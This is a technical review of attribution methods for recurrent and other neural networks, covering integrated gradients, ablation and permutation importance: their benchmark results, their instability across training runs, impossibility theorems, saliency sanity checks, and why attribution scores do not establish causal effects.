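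| Method | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% | Top 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG, zero baseline | 26.56 | 18.76 | 19.17 | 15.66 |
| IG, mean baseline | 29.53 | 29.34 | 25.54 | 18.70 |
| IG, random baseline | 37.16 | 25.10 | 22.77 | 11.00 |
| Ablation | 31.90 | 17.98 | 20.83 | 14.63 |
| Shuffling | 18.33 | 17.12 | 13.47 | 11.53 |
| DeepACTIF | 10.73 | 10.71 | 10.31 | 10.12 |

Permutation importance did better than ablation at every size, and better than IG in all but one case. This is expected because the test and permutation importance both favor features that help accuracy. Like ROAR, the test does not show which features the original LSTM used. The results are also noisy. With ablation's ranking, the error rose from 17.98 to 20.83 when the network received more features.

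DeepACTIF, Hosp's own method, divides the average activation linked to a feature by the standard deviation of that activation, so it gives high scores to features with strong and steady activations. It does not measure whether those activations affect the output. An activation that never changes would get an enormous score, even though it cannot help the network tell inputs apart. DeepACTIF still had the lowest error at every size, but its advantage over shuffling was statistically significant only for the top 20%.

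In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) retrained four types of network on the highest-scored time points instead of whole features. They blanked the remaining points in both the training and the test data, and repeated the test with more and more points kept. They report the area under the curve of accuracy against the percentage of points kept, up to 20%, so the maximum area is 20. They calculated IG on a convolutional network, and none of the networks was recurrent.

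| Data | Random scores | IG | TimeSliver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain recordings during sleep | 9.33 | 14.24 | 14.52 |
| Machine faults | 8.89 | 14.76 | 14.99 |
| Animal sounds | 9.06 | 8.34 | 11.35 |

IG was a close second to TimeSliver, the researchers' own model, on two datasets, but did worse than random scores on animal sounds. Random scoring keeps points from all over a recording, which may suit sounds whose pattern extends over time. On four artificial datasets with planted signals, IG always beat random scores, but its area under the precision–recall curve ranged from 0.36 to 0.73, against 0.94 to 0.99 for TimeSliver.

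On the brain recordings, retrained networks became less accurate when they received all the points. Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that some points mislead the network. Consistent with this, masking the points with the most negative scores raised the output for the predicted class. The positions of the blanks may also have helped the retrained networks, because the scores depend on the class that the first network predicted and the positions can pass that prediction on. The size of this effect is unknown, but it could benefit any method whose choice of points differs between classes.

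### A second network trained on incomplete histories

The recommendation benchmark from September 2026 produced some of the best results for IG. Pandey, Katariya and colleagues used histories of short videos, with 100 or 1,000 steps, and histories of 200 film ratings. Network A's scores determined how they sorted the time steps into 20 groups, from highest to lowest. They then masked one group at a time and recorded the average output of network B. Their measure is the correlation between a group's average score and B's output without that group, so −1 is the best possible result. For a convolutional network, the results include:

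| Method | Videos, 100 steps | Videos, 1,000 steps | Films, 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| IG | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| GradientSHAP | −0.99 | −0.94 | −0.79 |
| LIME | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.90 |

GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between baselines and the input, and LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for many masked copies of the input. Of the seven methods tested on the convolutional network, only IG stayed below −0.9 on all three tasks. Its scores were also among the least changed when the researchers blanked 5–25% of a history at random.

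These results don't carry over directly to LSTMs, because the benchmark included no recurrent network. It also didn't test single-entry ablation or permutation importance. It used zeros both as IG's baseline and as the mask, which gives IG the advantage described above, though GradientSHAP also used zeros and did much worse on films.

A correlation of −0.97 is also easier to achieve than it seems. The researchers average B's output over all the test histories before calculating the correlation, so errors for individual users can cancel. They also combine the numbers that describe each time step in a way that discards their signs, so a high-scoring group may contain interactions that lower the output as well as ones that raise it.

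### Agreement between training runs

Retraining a network from a different random start can change the scores of its inputs even if its accuracy stays the same. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues measured this in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Interspeech 2025), using wav2vec2, a transformer already trained on large amounts of speech. They trained nine copies to recognise a speaker's identity or gender, or the meaning of a spoken command. The copies were at least 99% accurate and almost always gave the same answers.

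For each recording, the researchers took the 20% of entries with the highest scores in each of two copies and measured the overlap. Random scores would overlap by about 20%. IG was generally the most consistent method, but its overlap stayed below 50% for most tasks. Adding up the scores within each word did not improve consistency. Ablating whole words improved it for spoken commands, whose meaning depends on specific words, but not for identity or gender.

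Shen and colleagues assume that copies with the same starting weights and nearly identical answers use the same parts of a recording. This may be wrong where the evidence is redundant. Clues to a speaker's identity occur throughout a recording, so two copies could rely on different clues, and accurate scores for them would then differ. High agreement does not prove accuracy either, as shown by the LSTM scores that were concentrated on the last time steps.

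*Do RUL explanations hold up?* tested the stability of input scores in LSTMs that predict an engine's remaining life. Adding a little noise to the sensor readings left the scores almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for both IG and ablation. Between two LSTMs trained from different random starts, the correlation was only 0.63 for IG and 0.56 for ablation. The noise test was too easy to pass to separate good scores from bad ones. Attention weights from a transformer also reached 0.98, but masking the entries they marked as important moved the predicted life by only 13 cycles, about a third as much as masking the entries marked by the LSTM's scores.

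In another experiment, Balestra and colleagues swapped the real column with a noise column, trained new networks on the swapped data and found that the scores often did not move with the signal. Because the networks were retrained, some of that disagreement may come from differences between them rather than from the attribution methods.

### Why the results conflict

On recurrent networks, neither IG nor ablation wins consistently:

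| Network and data | Measure | IG | Ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, engines in one operating condition | Change in predicted life, in cycles | 35.8 | 35.3 |
| LSTM, engines in six operating conditions | Change in predicted life, in cycles | 41.5 | 60.8 |
| SegRNN, electricity | Comprehensiveness | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| SegRNN, traffic | Comprehensiveness | 10.8 | 13.4 |
| GRU, artificial data | Cumulative prediction difference | 0.196 | 0.191 |
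| GRU, intensive care | Cumulative prediction difference | 0.342 | 0.016 |

Higher values are better in every row. The engine tests masked 20% of the entries.

The choice of measure explains much of the large gap in the last row. On the same GRU and the same patients, masking 20% of the entries at once gave a comprehensiveness of 0.001 for IG and −0.003 for ablation, with a standard error of 0.006 for IG, so this measure doesn't distinguish the two methods. IG's lead in the cumulative measure doesn't come only from using zeros as both baseline and mask. With averages as the mask and 10% of the entries removed, IG scored 0.243, while a form of ablation that takes replacements from other patients scored 0.127.

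Islam and Fox found the opposite order on the same hospital database, with 0.28 for IG and 0.51 for ablation on SegRNN. They used a different network, random replacements and a different measure, so the disagreement has no clear single cause. They call the measure a drop in AUC, the area under the ROC curve, but some drops are larger than the network's original AUC, such as a drop of 0.90 for a network with an AUC of 0.77. The figures therefore can't be plain losses of accuracy against the true outcomes, so they are weak evidence for either method.

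The engine tests all used the same method, type of network and measure, but ablation moved ahead of IG by almost half when the engines ran in six operating conditions instead of one. This may be because the zeros represented each sensor's average, which may not be a normal reading in any of the six conditions. Ablation led in both datasets with six conditions, but each test used only one LSTM and 20 engines.

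In the 2020 benchmark, the architecture had a larger effect on precision and recall than the attribution method did. Islam and Fox's electricity results show that the architecture can also change a method's score on a single measure. On a transformer, IG had by far the highest comprehensiveness, at 16.1 against 10.7 for ablation, but the worst sufficiency of all 11 methods. Removing the entries IG ranked highest changed the forecast a great deal, but those entries alone were not enough to reproduce it.

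The studies agree more about whether IG does better than chance. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested IG on three hospital tasks with three networks, including the recurrent StageNet. On a measure combining comprehensiveness and sufficiency, IG beat random scores in all nine combinations of task and network, while DeepLIFT and LIME did so in only six. These results, together with those on brain recordings, machine faults and recommendations, make it likely that IG usually finds something the network uses. The LSTMs in the 2020 benchmark and the animal sounds are exceptions, so a random control is worth including in any new test.

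There is less evidence on permutation importance. The 2020 benchmark, the padding study and probably Islam and Fox's comparison tested the output-based version, so its poor results there are weak evidence about the usual score. The gaze experiment is closer to what permutation importance is designed for, and shuffling did well in it.

### Running costs

Hosp measured the time and memory that each method needed per person on a laptop-class graphics card:

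| Method | Seconds | Memory (MB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepACTIF | 6.15 | 907 |
| Ablation | 9.23 | 983 |
| IG, mean baseline | 9.38 | 2,364 |
| Shapley values, most precise setting | 65.12 | 1,249 |
| Shuffling | 126.54 | 961 |

Shuffling took about 13 times as long as IG, but IG needed more than twice the memory because it calculates gradients. The ratios depend on settings such as the number of points on IG's path and the number of shuffles.

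The speech recordings had 16,000 values per second, so Shen and colleagues limited the computation needed for ablation by replacing 10-millisecond spans, which left 100 parts to ablate per second of audio. Methods that repeatedly run another method take the longest. On SegRNN, Islam and Fox report average times of 2.6 minutes for ablation, 2.5 minutes for WinTSR and 725 minutes for temporal saliency rescaling with IG.

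Even moderate computing times add up over a whole hospital database. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining 137,778 predictions of death would take about 300 hours with an approximation of Shapley values and 64 hours with LIME. IG with 50 steps was 36% faster than LIME, but they still consider it slow for large groups of patients.

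## What a score does and does not allow a reader to infer

An integrated gradients (IG) score depends on a network, a baseline and one input. Readers usually want to know more, such as what would happen if a patient's heart rate rose, which measurement matters most, or what causes the disease. They can rarely answer these questions from the score alone.

### "A positive score means that raising the input raises the output"

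Let f(x) = x/2. Let g rise in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, then fall by 1 per unit. Let k rise from 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then fall at the same rate. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2:

| Function | Output at 0, 1 and 2 | IG score | Ablation score | Slope at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| g | 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| k | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

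With only one input, completeness makes the IG score equal to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, however the function behaves between those points. So f and g get the same positive score, although raising x slightly raises f and lowers g. The score of k is 0, yet k responds more strongly than f to a small change in x.

Some people read a score of zero as "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's result. Shapley values are also complete, so they too give k a score of 0.

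### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every method that is both complete and linear has this problem. They call a method linear if, when the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. IG and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

The theorem treats reading a score as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within a distance δ of its actual value, and has two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The test turns the scores into a probability of rejecting "it rises". Its specificity is the lowest probability of keeping that answer among all models for which it is right. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all models for which "it falls" is right. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects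 at random with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. According to the theorem, no test that uses only the scores can beat this:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem assumes that at least some of the baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with linear pieces further away. ReLU networks meet the second condition. An LSTM can't reproduce linear pieces exactly because its gates are smooth, but it can come close, so the same warning probably applies.

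The proof shows how to build a model with any chosen local behaviour and any chosen score. Suppose the output near x = 2 must be 3 − x, which falls as x rises, and the IG score must be 5. The score is the output at x = 2, which is 1, minus the output at the baseline, x = 0, so the baseline output must be −4. A straight line from −4 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 1.5, followed by 3 − x, meets both requirements. Changing the baseline output can give any other score without changing the slope at x = 2.

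This worst-case result shows that any given test fails on some models, but not that training produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also average over the simple models a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and x = 1. They conclude that the score and the slope have opposite signs for 25–50% of these models. Their proof leaves out a term, so it guarantees this only when the baseline values average zero and are spread widely enough. With a single baseline of zero and n = 2, the score is a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 1, which is the case for about 15% of models.

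### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables covering wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone, and three were image collections. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. From these they determined whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then checked how well the scores predicted these results.

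IG and SHAP, a widely used approximation of Shapley values, did little better than random guessing in almost every case. Gradient scores and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the image data. IG generally did better with each feature's lowest value as its baseline than with zeros.

A 10% change stays close to the input, while IG compares the input with a distant baseline. This difference doesn't fully explain the results, because they were similar for changes between 1% and 50% of the range. The image results are weaker evidence, because the researchers scored single pixels, which rarely have much effect. None of the datasets was sequential.

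### Running the network instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on the inputs in question instead. Someone who wants to know how the predicted risk varies between heart rates of 100 and 130 can change the heart rate in the record and look at the outputs.

This method comes with a guarantee if the output cannot change by more than L per unit of the feature. Suppose the output is either constant within a distance δ or changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, n random evaluations then detect the change with probability

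1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

and never report a change that isn't there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, reaching 90% takes about 20,000 evaluations, or 20 seconds at 1,000 forward passes per second. Users rarely know L for a trained LSTM, so in practice they have to choose the number of runs without this guarantee.

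A single ablation is one such run. The theorem doesn't cover ablation, because ablation scores don't have to add up to the change in output. But ablation has the same limit when used to infer the slope, because the proof can use models that depend on only one feature. For those models, ablation gives the same score as IG from the same baseline, as in the table above.

An ablation score measures only the effect of the replacement the user made. It does not show the effect of other values, including those close to the actual reading, or of changing other entries at the same time. For text, *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) points out that leaving out or covering a word can also destroy the word order on which a recurrent network relies. A large score may then reflect the network's response to a broken sentence.

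Permutation importance doesn't show the direction of an effect. The score for x is twice the variance of x whether the network correctly predicts a target of x or a target of −x.

### "The top-ranked feature is the important one"

The networks min(1, x_1) and min(1, x_3) both fit the toy dataset exactly. IG for sequence A, ablation and permutation importance all rank x_1 first in the first network and x_3 first in the second. Each ranking is correct for its own network, but neither shows that one entry is more useful than the other for the task.

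Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about three properties of a ranking:

- It is **faithful** to a model if features with higher scores in that model rank higher.
- It is **stable** if it is the same for every model trained in the same way.
- It is **complete** if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of IG.

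If two models score a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking has to put one feature ahead of the other, say x_1 ahead of x_3. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that scores x_3 higher.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The core theorem assumes only that two such models exist, so the remaining question is how often they do. Caraker and colleagues argue that they exist for all correlated features with symmetrical roles, but concede that one step of this argument is informal.

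Most of the evidence comes from XGBoost, a method that builds a model from many decision trees. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on measurements of breast tumours and ranked the features by SHAP values. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, where 50% would mean their order was random. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. Correlation therefore makes a ranking unreliable mainly when the features are also similarly important. Data on 32,581 loans fit this pattern, with three correlated pairs of features but no unstable rankings.

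In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one pair of correlated features that changed order more than 10% of the time. This can have serious consequences for individuals. In a simulation of loan applications with five correlated income features, for 43% of rejected applicants, at least one of 25 similar models would have given a different main reason for the rejection.

Other models and methods were even less stable. In non-recurrent neural networks trained on the tumour data, 87% of feature pairs had flip rates above 10%. Repeating the SHAP calculation on one fixed network made only 11% of pairs unstable, so most of the variation came from training. In tree models, 91% of pairs were unstable with permutation importance, compared with 41% with SHAP values. These percentages are probably too high, because each run also used a different split of the data. In a separate test on tree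 models, keeping the data fixed reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435.

None of these tests used a recurrent network, but the IG scores of the engine LSTMs described earlier changed considerably between training runs, which suggests a similar problem. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) also reports that image networks trained from different random starts can give qualitatively different attributions, including with IG.

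### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values. The average is stable if there are enough models, and features with equal roles come out tied. To order a pair correctly about 95% of the time, their formula requires

M = 2.71·σ²/Δ²

models, where Δ is the average difference between the two scores and σ is its standard deviation from model to model. If σ is five times Δ, this means 68 models. On the tumour data, the order of the two size measurements still flipped 30% of the time with averages over 25 models. The paper reports no flips with 50, but only 50 models existed, so every average of 50 used the same ones.

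To find unstable pairs with less computation, the paper suggests training five models, dividing the average difference by its standard error, and treating results above 1.96 as stable. With only five models, the usual t-test would require 2.78. Passing the test also shows only that the average order is reliable. By the paper's formula, a pair that barely passes with 25 models would be reversed in about 35% of individual models, far above the paper's limit of 2.5%.

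Averaged scores describe a type of model trained on certain data, so an auditor can't use them to learn what the network now in use relies on. A faithful ranking exists for that network, which is consistent with the theorem. That ranking is misleading if presented as a finding about the disease or about all networks of that kind. For correlated features, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total and describing its members as interchangeable.

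### "A convincing map shows what the network learned"

A map of scores can look sensible even if the network has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checked how much the maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. If a map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

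Gradient scores changed a great deal and so passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, failed because its maps stayed almost the same. IG gave a mixed result. Its map for a picture of a bird still showed the outline after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of absolute scores stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, so the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

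The factor x_i − x'_i in IG's formula explains the outline, because it depends on the input and the baseline but not on the network. The same can happen with a time series. Suppose three standardised readings are 0.1, 0 and 3, the baseline is 0, and the network happens to have average slopes of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.3. The scores are then 0.05, 0 and −0.9. The spike gets the largest absolute score, as a doctor would expect, even though the network has not been trained on any data.

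Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found faults in the test itself. A picture of a single digit contains nothing else to highlight, so a method may highlight the digit for both trained and random networks. They made a harder task by placing two pictures side by side, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant picture for the trained network and both pictures for a random one, so it had failed the original test at least partly because of the task.

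Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two other objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, the randomisation test rewards maps for being different, which gives noisy methods an advantage because pure noise differs from everything. Second, randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers ignore part of an image, an accurate map should give that part low scores both before and after randomisation. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than IG and gradient scores in a masking test, but worse than both in the randomisation test.

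Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. Given the objections of Binder and colleagues, meeting a fixed limit on similarity isn't even necessary. A method can also be designed to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input so that the outline of a digit disappears when the labels are random, but this doesn't prove the remaining scores are accurate.

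The test is still useful as a control for a particular map. Someone who scores a trained LSTM can also score one with random weights, keeping the signs of the scores. If both give similar scores, the pattern probably comes from the data and the baseline.

### Shifted inputs and altered networks

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether scores change when only the encoding of the data changes. One network took images of digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. The two networks had identical outputs and slopes, so their gradient scores matched, but their IG scores differed when both used a baseline of zeros.

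Using the darkest pixel value as the baseline removed the difference. The researchers then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant to every image, and again used constants in the network to compensate for it. The checkerboard appeared in the IG maps with either baseline, although it did not affect the predictions.

These failures come from the baseline. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two calculations compare the digit with different images. If the user shifts the baseline together with the data, x_i − x'_i and all the slopes along the path stay the same, and so do the scores. This applies to the checkerboard too. In a hospital record, a temperature of zero means something different in degrees Celsius than in degrees above normal, so a published score is hard to interpret without its baseline and units. Permutation importance scores stay the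 same without any adjustment, because the method takes its replacements from the shifted data.

Developers can also manipulate scores deliberately. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed that developers can alter text networks, including an LSTM, so that irrelevant words get high gradient scores, with almost no loss of accuracy. IG was the most resistant of the gradient methods they tested. They recommend checking a network with several methods that are as different from each other as possible. An auditor who suspects manipulation should therefore include some that don't use gradients, such as ablation.

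### "Important to the model means causal in the world"

Ablation, IG and permutation importance describe only how the network responds to its inputs. Ablation, for example, changes a patient's record but does nothing to the patient. None of the three therefore shows what would happen if a doctor treated the patient.

The model's effect and the real one can even have opposite signs. Suppose doctors order more tests for sicker patients, so that the number of tests t always equals the severity of the illness s. Each test slightly reduces the risk, because it helps the doctors choose a treatment:

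risk = s − 0.2·t

Because s equals t throughout the data, a network that sees only t can predict the risk perfectly with 0.8·t. With a zero baseline, IG and ablation both give t a score of 4 for a patient with five tests. The permutation importance of t is also positive. A manager who concluded from these scores that tests are dangerous and cancelled one of the patient's tests would raise the patient's risk by 0.2. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the network already predicts the risk exactly.

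A real cause can also score zero. If an infection raises the risk only by raising the heart rate, a network that has the heart rate as an input can predict the risk without using the infection. All three methods would then correctly give the infection a score of zero.

When two features are correlated, either can explain the data, which makes causes hard to separate and rankings unstable. Caraker and colleagues note that an intervention can resolve this if it fully breaks the correlation, for example by setting one feature independently of the other. The number of observations needed then no longer depends on how strongly the features were correlated. Only weakening the correlation doesn't remove the problem. Ablation breaks the correlation only in the network's input and provides no new observations of patients.

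### What defenders can reply

One defence is that critics judge the scores on tasks they weren't designed for. IG divides the difference between two outputs among the entries, and the functions f and g have the same difference to divide. Yona and Greenfeld suggest comparing methods on specific tasks instead of ruling any of them out altogether. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradient scores reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided that the changes are small enough. This defence works only if people who publish scores also state the narrow question they are using them to answer, because readers can't tell that from a coloured map alone.

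Another reply is that the theorems assume the network could be any model in a very large class, while a user may know that it is simpler. For linear models, IG identifies the effect of each feature exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that gradient scores did better on tables than on images because the networks trained on tables were simpler. But their theorem still holds when there is a limit on how steep the network can be. A stronger restriction may answer the question without any score. For example, if a network's design ensures that its output never falls as temperature rises, the user already knows the direction of the effect.

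Developers can also train networks to be easier to explain. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that its method stayed relatively stable on networks manipulated to give misleading gradients, while gradient-based methods did much worse. Like the saliency-guided training described earlier, such approaches don't help with a network already in use.

The most convincing defence of scores is that they can suggest hypotheses for other tests to confirm or reject. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* gives an example from an LSTM that classified film reviews. The researchers used scores from their own method to choose words that might mislead the network, then tested those words by editing reviews. The network rated "Occasionally melodramatic, it's also extremely effective" as positive with 99.74% confidence. Replacing "extremely" with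 "terribly" changed the rating to negative, with 99.00% confidence. This change is direct evidence that the network misreads "terribly", whether or not the scores that led to the test were accurate.

In this role, a score that wrongly suggests a dependence wastes only the time needed to test it, but a score that misses a dependence can leave it undiscovered. Someone who tested only the entries with high single-entry ablation scores would test nothing in sequence A, because all three entries score 0.
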